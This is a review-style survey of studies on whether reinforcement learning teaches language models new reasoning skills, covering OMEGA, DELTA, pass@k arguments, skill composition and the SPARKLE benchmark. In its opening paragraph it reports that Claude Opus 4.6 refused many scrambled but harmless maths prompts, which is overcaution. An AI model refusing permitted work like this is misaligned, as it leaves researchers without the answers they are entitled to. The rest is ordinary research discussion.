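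*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher test that scrambles the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. It uses 13 alterations, such as reversing every word or mixing two problems together word by word, and gives the model instructions for undoing them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, so its lower score is weak evidence about its reasoning. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some alterations. Some of these failures may reflect the extra length needed for decoding, because answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong.

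Adding a contradiction to a problem seems to make models fail more often than rewording it does. Entrants in the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Frieday, Blank and colleagues, 2026) use a model's internal workings to predict whether it will still answer an olympiad problem correctly after the problem is changed. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) examined which changes made answers fragile, meaning that at least one type of change lowered accuracy by 25 points or more. The most common cause, in 43% of cases across eight systems, was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the correct response was that no solution exists. Rewording and other surface changes were each the cause in 10% of cases or fewer. These shares come from only seven problems, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion.

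Ishraq and colleagues tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B on AMC problems from a set of 164 with contradictions that people had checked. The model never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. It had lost only 2.6% of its loose score when VAR-MATH changed the numbers in AMC problems. Evidently, it can apply a method to new numbers without checking that the problem makes sense. RLVR may encourage this, because every training problem normally has a stored answer and the model gets no reward for reporting that no answer exists. Testing Skywork's starting model on the same contradictions would show whether RL made this failure worse.

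## Problems that are harder, combined, or need a new method

A model that handles new numbers may still fail when a problem takes more steps, needs two methods at once, or calls for a method the model has never practised. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark that tests these three cases separately. On it, RL helped considerably with harder problems, a little with combined ones, and hardly at all with those that needed a new method. Later experiments mostly had similar results for new methods, but in some of them RL taught models to combine skills, while in others it did so only under certain conditions.

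### Matched training and test sets

OMEGA has 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator is a program that fills in one template and works out the correct answer. It has a complexity parameter, such as the size of a matrix or the number of corners of a polygon. Sun and colleagues use the generators to make matched training and test sets for three kinds of generalisation based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

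Exploratory generalisation means applying a practised method to more complex problems. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon is tested on a dodecagon.

Compositional generalisation means combining skills that the model practised separately. In one example, the model trains separately on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

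Transformative generalisation means giving up a familiar method for a different one. In one training problem, the model has to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by going through the cases. In the test problem, it has to count the n-letter words that can be made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Going through the cases is impractical for a general n. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words as if there were unlimited copies of each letter, then subtract the three words that use a single letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

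The compositional and transformative tests overlap somewhat. In the polynomial example, the training question asks for real roots, but the common factor x² + 1 has none. A model that applied its two practised skills exactly as it learned them would miss the answer. Some failures on the compositional test may therefore be failures to find a new method.

### RL on harder problems

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each setting. In the exploratory experiments, they trained on problems of complexity levels 1 and 2 and used level 3 as the out-of-distribution test. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who owns what. The starting model solved 30% of these, and RL added 61 points at the trained levels and 53 at level 3. In geometry, the starting model solved fewer than 15% of the problems, and RL added 31 points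 at the trained levels and 8 at level 3.

Training on easier problems sometimes helped little with harder ones. Training on the first two levels of highest-common-factor problems raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%, and training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 unchanged at 3%. Complexity in this family is measured by the size of the answer, so these failures may have more to do with long calculations than with the method.

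OMEGA also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. They solved nearly all the problems at the lowest complexity and almost none at the highest. Those scores are now out of date, but the training experiments are still more useful because they compare a model with its own earlier version.

A smaller study suggests that applying a learned method to harder problems may require some hard problems in the training data. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed, so that it could not rely on ordinary arithmetic. One model had learned by SFT to find an unknown starting number by undoing the steps from the end. It solved almost all problems with 2 to 5 steps but only 38.9% of those with 6 to 9. RL on the longer problems raised this to 96.0%, while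 RL on the shorter ones lowered it to 25.6%. The shorter problems provided little training signal for GRPO because the model already solved nearly all of them. OMEGA's logic puzzles left much more room for improvement at the training levels.

### RL and unfamiliar methods

On OMEGA's transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings after RL. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model's working showed that it still used the ordinary method and succeeded on easy variants where that method was enough.

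In another setting, the task was to find the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. RL raised accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 points but lowered it on the transformative version from 70% to 40%. Sun and colleagues think that RL reinforced patterns from the training problems at the expense of exploring other approaches. This is plausible, but a lower score from single attempts does not show that the model had completely lost the other approach, since it may only have become less likely to try it.

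These results are not very surprising, since every training problem rewards the familiar method and none rewards a change of method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested what happens when the training problems reward a method the model lacks. In some of their problems, the model is given the starting number and must find the result, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. They fine-tuned one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture, then trained all three with RL on both problem types. The table gives percentage accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps.

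| Method taught before RL | Problem asks for | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Result | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Starting number | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Result | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Starting number | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | Result | 64.3 | 97.1 |
| Both | Starting number | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The model that could already use both methods quickly learned which one to use. The models that could use only one never found the other, although RL would have rewarded them for it. They scored 11% or 12% on problems that didn't suit their method, which is about what guessing would give, since there are only 11 possible answers. In a group of eight guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 53%. GRPO training therefore produced plenty of rewards, but most were for lucky guesses and carried little information about how to solve the problem. A larger model, or more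 than a few hundred steps of training, might have produced the missing method. Within those limits, the experiment supports OMEGA's finding that RL rarely produces a new method.

### From no successes to near-perfect scores

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, applied OMEGA's three categories to programming in a benchmark called DELTA. They also asked whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it has never solved before.

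For this, the researchers used Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language with two kinds of instruction. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and chooses the next step based on that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. In a family of problems called HAS, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Both the language and the problems were new, so the model could not have seen solutions to them.

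Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero on HAS, and ordinary GRPO did not improve it because every program received a reward of 0. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. Progress on this measure stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. But partial credit had brought the model close enough to a solution for training to continue with rewards only for fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved essentially all of the 100 test problems.

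Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, after an effect in supervised learning where a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to generalise. The resemblance is loose, because here success on the training problems themselves arrived late. The jump could also come from steady compounding rather than a sudden discovery. When correct programs are rare, GRPO has few to reinforce, but each success makes further successes more likely, so the success rate can look flat for hundreds of steps and then rise steeply.

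The same pattern appeared with another model, Nemotron-14B, and with other problem families, but not with all of them. On a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit rose a little, but no program ever passed all its tests. Practice on easier families could replace partial credit, but only if they were related to the target. A family about matching colour patterns prepared the model for HAS, while a similarly difficult one about treating colours as binary digits did not.

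DELTA tests transfer on a different task, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. Training covered six simple problem families, such as a rotating container, a moving container and gravity. After RL, the model solved 70% to 85% of new problems at the training difficulty, 50% to 75% at the next level, 15% to 50% at the one after that, and fewer than 10% of the hardest.

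Results on combined problems were much better than in OMEGA. On unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, accuracy rose from near zero to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because the model can merge parts of two programs, whereas a combined mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning.

Accuracy on the transformative problems stayed near zero. These problems used scenes whose starting conditions made the ball's path repeat exactly. But a model could also get the right positions by simulating the motion correctly, without noticing the repetition. The failures could come from accumulated rounding errors or from the changed question format, so this test is weak evidence that the model lacked a new idea.

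### Does RL add abilities?

DELTA was partly a reply to Yue and colleagues (2025), who asked whether RL gives language models any reasoning ability that their starting models lack. In Sun and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their starting models when each had only a few attempts per problem, but that the starting models did equally well or better with many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the starting model limits what the trained model can do. On this view, RL makes existing abilities more reliable but does not add new ones.

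The argument depends on how pass@k works. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 2% to 60%. Pass@1 then rises by 58 points. In 128 attempts, the starting model has a 92% chance of at least one success and the trained model is almost certain to succeed, so the difference in pass@128 is only about 8 points. The trained model is far more useful, but the starting model could already solve the problem.

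The starting model can also overtake the trained one. Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each on 5% of attempts. After RL, the model always solves the first and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 50%, but its pass@128 is also 50%, compared with 99.9% for the starting model. Curves that cross like this show that the trained model has lost some of the starting model's range, which a gap that only narrows doesn't show.

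The result also depends on the problems, because the gap between the RL-trained model and the starting model has to narrow when the starting model can solve nearly all of them in enough attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this happened in the earlier experiments, and that averaging over easy and hard problems hid what RL had added. They tested the idea with artificial functions that change a string of letters. One function removes adjacent repeated letters, so that "tiheass" becomes "tiheas", and another reverses the string. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and so on.

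With more attempts, the gap between their RL-trained model and its starting model narrowed on Levels 1 and 2, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but widened on harder levels. At Level 5, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model whose pretraining data the researchers knew exactly. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

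These results, together with DELTA, show that RL can make some practically unsolvable problems solvable. They are still consistent with the claim that standard RLVR fails when the model never succeeds. In DELTA, standard GRPO failed, and the model first needed partial credit or practice on related problems.

A pass@k of zero shows that successes are rare but not necessarily impossible. If DELTA sampled 128 programs for each of the 100 test problems and none was correct, the average success rate was probably below 3 in 12,800, or about 0.02%. This is a failure for practical purposes, but it doesn't show whether RL created the solution or found one that was extremely unlikely.

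Pass@k also doesn't show what changed inside a solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3¹⁰, about 6 in a million, and even its pass@128 is below 0.1%. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. This would look like a new ability on a pass@k graph, but the model could already perform every step, so one could reasonably call the change greater reliability. Much of the dispute is about which of these descriptions to use.

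Guessing causes the opposite error. With the 11 possible answers in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic, a model that guesses at random has a pass@32 of 95%. Large values of k are informative only when the answer is very hard to guess, as with a long string or a program that has to pass many tests.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

A model that can do ten steps separately may still fail to do them in sequence. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that RL's success on out-of-distribution problems comes largely from recombining familiar steps. If so, testing how well a model combines steps also tests how RL generalises more broadly.

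In OMEGA, RL on single skills did not usually lead to success on combinations. It often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by 6 points or less, and accuracy on the polynomial problems did not rise at all. The two best pairs improved by 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one skill in a pair with a similar one, the gain shrank, so the trained skills did help somewhat. Some skills were also still weak after training. Accuracy on a pattern-matching task rose only from 6% to 22%, so a model would still fail most problems that need that skill, however well it combined skills.

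Yuan and colleagues controlled for this by teaching their model the separate skills before RL. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own correct answers to teach it 25 string functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16". During RL, the prompts gave only the names, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each function. The team used some of the functions for RL and kept the rest for testing.

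After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function test problems. It solved fewer than 25% of two-function problems and almost none with three functions. If it could combine functions freely, it should have solved about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the two-function problems. After RL on two-function problems, it solved 64% of new two-function problems, about 30% with three functions and 15% with four, although it had never trained on more than two. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same two-function problems gave 15% with two functions and at most 2.6% with three.

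RL on two-function problems also changed the mistakes the model made on three-function problems. In most of its wrong answers before RL, the model ignored that the functions were combined, and in most of the rest it misread how. After RL, it never ignored the combination, and most of its mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly. This supports the conclusion that RL had taught the model how to combine functions.

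The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding two-function problems raised it to 35%. None of the models had any RL on Countdown. Yuan and colleagues describe composition as a general skill that works wherever the model knows the basic steps. But Countdown also requires much trial and error, so the model may have benefited from learning to work through longer answers.

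### Longer problems and new structures

A problem that combines more steps is usually also longer, so an improvement on it could come from handling length or from combining skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented every solution to a Countdown puzzle as a tree, so that 9/3 + 1 and 8/2 + 5 share the pattern A/B + C. This let them test longer puzzles and new patterns separately.

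After GRPO training on puzzles with three and four numbers, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had a pass@32 of 68% to 75% on puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% on puzzles with six. To test composition at a fixed length, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. The 1.5B model learned to use these patterns anyway. RL taught it when to use them, since the starting model could already write expressions of this form but very rarely did so on the puzzles where they were correct, even with a very large number of attempts.

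Park and colleagues object that earlier studies, including one by Yuan and colleagues, treat composition simply as chaining more steps. This criticism is fair for the tests with three or more functions, but it applies less to the two-function test, which kept the length fixed and used functions that had not appeared in RL training.

Park and colleagues also found that the structure of a solution affects its difficulty. Patterns that divide the work evenly, such as (A + B)/(C − D), were the most reliable. The smallest model had particular trouble with patterns like A/(B − C/D), where it has to write the division before working out the complicated part that follows. When it used a division pattern with the complicated part at the end, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when that part came first. This 16-point difference shrinks to 1 point for the 3B model and 3 points for the 7B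 model. With subtraction, the 7B model did slightly better when the complicated part came last. These results suggest that the need to plan ahead is not the fundamental barrier that Park and colleagues call it.

### From combined tasks to single skills

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single skills with training on combinations of skills. Their tasks involve data structures such as lists. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

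One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on combined tasks, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for combined tasks. Training on combined tasks greatly improved performance on those tasks and was about as good for single operations. The difference was larger when the tasks mixed insertions and deletions, and largest when the model had to merge the results of several separate calculations. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern on the mixed tasks.

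He and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. If a model makes mistakes on a share ε of single operations, its failure rate on a combined task is at most

C × ε

C depends on how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise in the combined task. For a task with T operations, C equals T when the coverage is as good as possible. With 20 operations and an error rate of 2%, up to 40% of the answers could then be wrong, or 33% if the errors are independent. C is larger when combined tasks lead to situations that are rare in single-operation training, and the bound gives no guarantee when they lead to situations that never occur there. Errors don't accumulate when going from combined tasks to single operations. If a mistake in the first operation always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 10% of combined tasks can get at most 10% of first operations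 wrong.

Part of the asymmetry is almost inevitable, because every combined task contains single operations. The comparison also favours the combined tasks because it matches the number of training steps. Each combined task has 5 to 10 operations, so the model practised several times as many per answer. Matching the total number of operations would show how much of the advantage comes from combining them. The advice to include combined tasks in training is sensible either way.

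In a small experiment on software tools, training on requests that need several tool calls also transferred better to single-call requests than the reverse. However, the calls run in parallel and do not use one another's results, so the experiment is a rather weak test of composition.

### Why the results on composition conflict

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition in modular arithmetic, by chaining problems so that each part needed the answer to the previous one. RL on problems with three to five parts improved performance substantially when the SFT data included some two-part examples, but not at all when it didn't, even though the model could solve the separate parts. They conclude that RL can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

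The table compares the experiments. Every starting model had presumably seen some combined tasks in pretraining, so the second column lists only the examples that researchers added.

| Task | Combined examples added before RL | Combined problems in RL | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA mathematics | None | None | Mostly 0 to 6 points gained |
| DELTA bouncing balls | None | None | From near zero to 60–70% |
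| String functions | None | None | Under 25% with two functions |
| String functions | None | Two functions | 64% with two functions, about 30% with three |
| Data structures | None | None | Little or no gain |
| Data structures | None | 5 to 10 operations | Large gain |
| Modular arithmetic | None | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Modular arithmetic | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large gain |

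Most of the disagreement comes from whether the RL data included combined problems. Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's results were weak because its data lacked them, and their own experiment supports this, since the same model succeeded only when trained on combined problems. DELTA is the exception. All of its families involve a ball bouncing inside a polygon, so a program that handles a rotating container may need only a small addition to handle gravity as well. The model had probably also seen many programs that combine such features.

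The modular arithmetic result needs another explanation, because RL did include combined problems there. One likely reason is that those problems started with three parts, while Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, which their model could already sometimes combine correctly. The two-part SFT examples may have supplied this missing first step, much as partial credit did in DELTA.

How easily a model can guess the answers may matter as well. In modular arithmetic, a model that can't combine the parts will still guess the right answer about one time in eleven, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess. A string is much harder to guess, so a reward in Yuan and colleagues' experiment nearly always meant that the model had combined the functions correctly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.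 Repeating their experiment with two-part problems during RL, and then with a larger set of possible answers, would show which of these differences matters.

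## Testing planning, knowledge and sub-steps separately

A model that fails a long mathematics problem may have chosen a poor approach, failed to recall a theorem or made a mistake in one step. The answer is wrong in all three cases, so a score can't show which weakness RL has reduced. One way to find out is to give the model part of the solution and measure how much its score changes.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) built SPARKLE, a benchmark that tests planning, knowledge and sub-steps separately, and used it on a model before and after RL. They report that supplied plans hurt the starting model much more than the RL-trained models, and that supplied facts hurt the starting model but helped the RL-trained ones. These differences are probably real, but many may come from the starting model's trouble with prompts and answer formats.

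### Three kinds of help

One SPARKLE problem asks for the whole number n in a counterexample to a conjecture of Euler's:

133⁵ + 110⁵ + 84⁵ + 27⁵ = n⁵

The reference solution uses remainders. The left side is divisible by 2 and by 3, and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The same must be true of n, so n is 24 more than a multiple of 30. Since n is greater than 133, it could be 144, 174, 204 and so on. Comparing sizes rules out 174 and above, which leaves 144.

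Wang and colleagues test three kinds of help separately. The first is a plan. For this problem, it lists six steps, from finding the remainders to testing the last candidates, but doesn't carry them out. The second is a list of facts, including Fermat's little theorem (which links the remainders of n⁵ to those of n) and the Chinese remainder theorem (which combines several remainders into one). The third is a chain of subproblems, in which the model has to find, in order, the remainders of n⁵, the remainder of n on division by 30, the candidates above 133, an upper bound, and n. With each question, the model is given the original problem and the earlier questions with their answers.

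Each pattern of success and failure has a natural reading, but usually another explanation as well.

| Result | Natural reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only with the plan | Can carry out the steps but not choose them | The plan also names a theorem the model had not recalled |
| Succeeds only with the facts | Can reason but did not recall a theorem | The theorems reveal which method to use |
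| Fails even with the plan | Cannot carry out the steps | The plan conflicts with the model's own approach |
| Fails even with the facts | Cannot reason from them | The model lacked a plan |
| Solves the problem but fails a subproblem | Reached the answer through a flawed step | Took a different route |

Several of these alternatives arise because the three kinds of help overlap, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the Euler problem, the second step of the plan is to apply Fermat's little theorem, which is also on the list of facts. Anyone who sees the Chinese remainder theorem on that list can guess that the solution uses remainders. Supplying the plan and the facts together would help to separate their effects. If the facts raised the score on their own but added nothing once the model had the plan, they had probably helped by hinting at the plan.

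### SPARKLE's problems and models

GPT-4.1 wrote the plans, facts and subproblems, using the reference solutions and internet access. A second GPT-4.1 agent checked the results, and the pipeline regenerated any that failed. Graduate students with an advanced mathematics background then validated the output. The benchmark has 2,564 problems across 9 areas of mathematics and 10 difficulty levels, with the levels based on GPT-4.1's ratings. Just over half are GSM8K's test problems, which are at the easiest level.

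The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 40,000 problems, without SFT first. In a second stage, they continued training on 5,700 problems that the first RL model had failed in all 20 attempts, and included anything from none to all of a worked solution in the prompt. The table gives pass@1 in per cent without help, averaged over eight answers per problem.

| Benchmark | Starting model | First RL stage | Second RL stage |
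|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 | 44.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 71.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

The second-stage model was trained to continue from other people's solutions, which could in itself make it better at using a plan. This training can't explain the main results, because the first-stage model didn't have it and responded to plans and facts in much the same way as the second-stage model.

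### Scores with a plan or with facts

Adding a plan to the prompt lowered the starting model's score on every benchmark except GSM8K, where plans sometimes prevented arithmetic slips. In a problem about 16 eggs, for example, the model had calculated 16 − 3 − 4 as 12. Given a plan, it first added 3 and 4, then subtracted 7 from 16 and got 9. The RL-trained models' scores stayed the same or rose slightly on four benchmarks and fell on AIME 2024, the hardest, where the second-stage model went from 50.4% to 47.9%.

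The paper's abstract presents it as surprising that plans hurt performance on the hardest benchmarks. The evidence for this is weak for the RL-trained models. With eight answers to each of 30 problems, a fall of 2.5 points is only six answers out of 240, which could easily be chance. The starting model's losses are more convincing because they also appear on larger benchmarks.

The models differed more in how they responded to facts. Facts lowered the starting model's score by an average of 5.4 points across the five benchmarks, but raised the scores of the first- and second-stage models by 4.3 and 4.2 points. The RL-trained models benefited most on the harder problems. However, the paper's analysis by difficulty level describes modest improvements for the starting model too, which is hard to reconcile with its average loss.

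In a check on larger models, Qwen2.5-32B improved with both plans and facts before any RL. A version that other researchers had trained with RL rose from 63.0% to 64.2% with plans and to 69.8% with facts. RL-trained models of both sizes therefore benefited from facts, but only the smaller model did worse with them before RL. A large enough model seems able to use supplied information without RL.

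Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, also found that supplying facts helps models without reasoning training. They had DeepSeek-R1 extract short statements of fact from models' reasoning on science questions, then added these to other models' prompts. With these facts, ordinary instruction-tuned models could beat versions fine-tuned for reasoning by 10% or more. Reasoning models also improved when given the same facts.

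In one experiment by Li and colleagues, facts from a reasoning model's output could help the model it was trained from, even when that model already knew them. The facts evidently helped because the relevant ones had already been selected, a task close to planning. A gain from supplied facts therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a gap in knowledge. Li and colleagues trained their own reasoning models with SFT, so their results don't show what RL does to the recall of facts.

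### Success on every subproblem

The third test scores a problem 1 if the model solves all of its subproblems and 0 otherwise. On AIME 2024, the starting model averaged 3.3% on this test and 16.7% on the original problems, while the second-stage model averaged 17.5% and 50.4% respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL-trained models still struggle with subproblems, and suggest that future training should prioritise high-level strategy.

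Much of the gap may come from the scoring, which gives credit only if every answer is right, as VAR-MATH's strict score does. The subproblem score also rose about fivefold with RL, compared with about threefold for the ordinary score, so the results give little reason to think that RL neglects the smaller steps.

Some subproblems are also hard to grade. In the Euler problem, the fourth question asks for an upper bound on n. The reference solution shows that n is below 174, but a more careful use of the same inequality shows that n is at most 165. Both bounds are correct, but a grader that accepts only one number would reject the other. Splitting problems reliably is difficult even in a narrow field. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), which works on symbolic differentiation, reports that 21.6% of informal decompositions failed formal checks, such as whether the subproblem was easier than the original and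 helped to solve it.

The success rate at each position in the chain would be more useful than the all-or-nothing score. For example, if most models could find the remainders in the Euler problem but not combine them, the success rate would drop sharply at the second question.

### When the starting model fails through format

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depends heavily on the prompt. It scored 44.0% on MATH-500 in the SPARKLE experiment, but 68.5% when Wu and colleagues tested it without a chat template. SPARKLE's first RL stage raised the score to 80.0%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain would be 11.5 points instead of 36.

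*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to 20% of this model's answers on MATH-500 degenerated into repetition, which can prevent it from giving a final result. A single worked example in the prompt raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%.

SPARKLE's RL runs trained the answer format directly, giving a reward of 2 for a correct answer in the right format, 1 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and −1 for anything else. When a plan or a list of facts makes the prompt longer, the starting model may stop following the format or start repeating itself, while the RL-trained model has been trained extensively to avoid this. Wang and colleagues note that starting models' scores vary a lot with the wording of instructions.

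Format doesn't explain every gain from RL. *What Outcome RL Buys* examined 121 problems that at first only the RL-trained models solved. The starting models solved 87 of them with 56 more attempts, and the form of the answer was the whole difference in only 9 cases. For SPARKLE, one could estimate the effect of format by adding a worked example to every prompt, or by comparing the correct plan with an equally long plan for a different problem.

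*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) used such mismatched plans with a diffusion language model, which fills in many parts of a text at once. It also checked whether plans helped only by revealing the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 75.6% without a plan and 80.1% with plans that did not contain the answer. But plans from a weak 3-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, so the effect of a plan depends on its quality.

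### Plans that conflict with the model's approach

A correct plan can still be a bad one for a particular model. In the Euler problem, a model might use the fact that a whole number and its fifth power end in the same digit. The left side ends in 4, so n does too. Of 134, 144, 154 and 164, only 144 is divisible by 3, as n must be. A model that solves the problem this way doesn't need the Chinese remainder theorem, and a plan that includes it would only create more chances for mistakes.

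Wang and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024. Two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack of n, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the values of n up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. Without a plan, the second-stage model wrote a short Python program and gave its output as 809, which is correct. Given a plan to find a pattern in small cases and generalise, it found that the second player wins if n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, but it missed the multiples of 5 and answered 405.

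The plan may have spoiled a good strategy. But the paper doesn't mention any tool for running code, so the model probably wrote the code's output itself, and it may have remembered the answer. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems correctly when it saw only the first 40% of each problem, as many as when it saw the whole problem. On contaminated problems, a plan could lower the score by leading the model away from an answer it remembers.

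Wang and colleagues suggest that RL helps models form and follow their own strategies. Stable scores with a supplied plan are consistent with this, but also with RL mainly making each step more reliable. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, favour the second explanation. They graded the plans and the execution in models' own solutions to MATH-500 problems and found that GRPO mainly improved execution. But even their smallest model already had a valid plan for most problems, which left little room for planning to improve, so harder problems might give a different result.

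Giving a model more of a solution doesn't always help more. For 68% to 75% of problems in *Hint Tuning* (2026), success rose and fell as the hint grew longer. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) inserted the complete correct solution into models' reasoning, and they still got some problems wrong. A model that fails despite help may therefore not have used it, so the failure is weak evidence of whether the model could reason from the facts.

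One remedy is to take the help from the RL-trained model itself. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) lets the starting model write a solution but substitutes the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differ, at about 4% of positions. The measure is

share recovered = (score with substitutions − starting score) / (RL score − starting score)

Its subtitle describes RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". This kind of help fits the model much better than a human plan does, but it is harder to interpret, because a substituted token might change the strategy or just correct a calculation.

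*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) samples several continuations from a point in the model's own solution, without supplying any extra information. If any continuation succeeds, it classifies the problem as one of execution, and otherwise as one of knowledge. The knowledge label is uncertain because, as with any pass@k of zero, more samples might have produced a success.

### Tasks that leave only execution

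A task with only one sensible plan avoids the conflict between plans. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and had no strategy to choose, so any failure was one of execution.

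Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If a model gets each step right with a fixed chance p, it has an even chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so a small gain in reliability can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. In fact, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, apparently because they were continuing the pattern of errors.

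Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. When models had to execute many steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed within four steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. This suggests that much of reasoning models' advantage comes from better execution. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, though, because R1 also wrote out its work.

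### Rating what each problem demands

These tests all intervene in the solution. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the problems unchanged and rates what each one requires. It uses 18 scales, including logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning and five areas of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and about a tenth as many people should be able to meet the demand at each successive level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with those of five human annotators.

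The ratings show that benchmarks often test more than their names suggest. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

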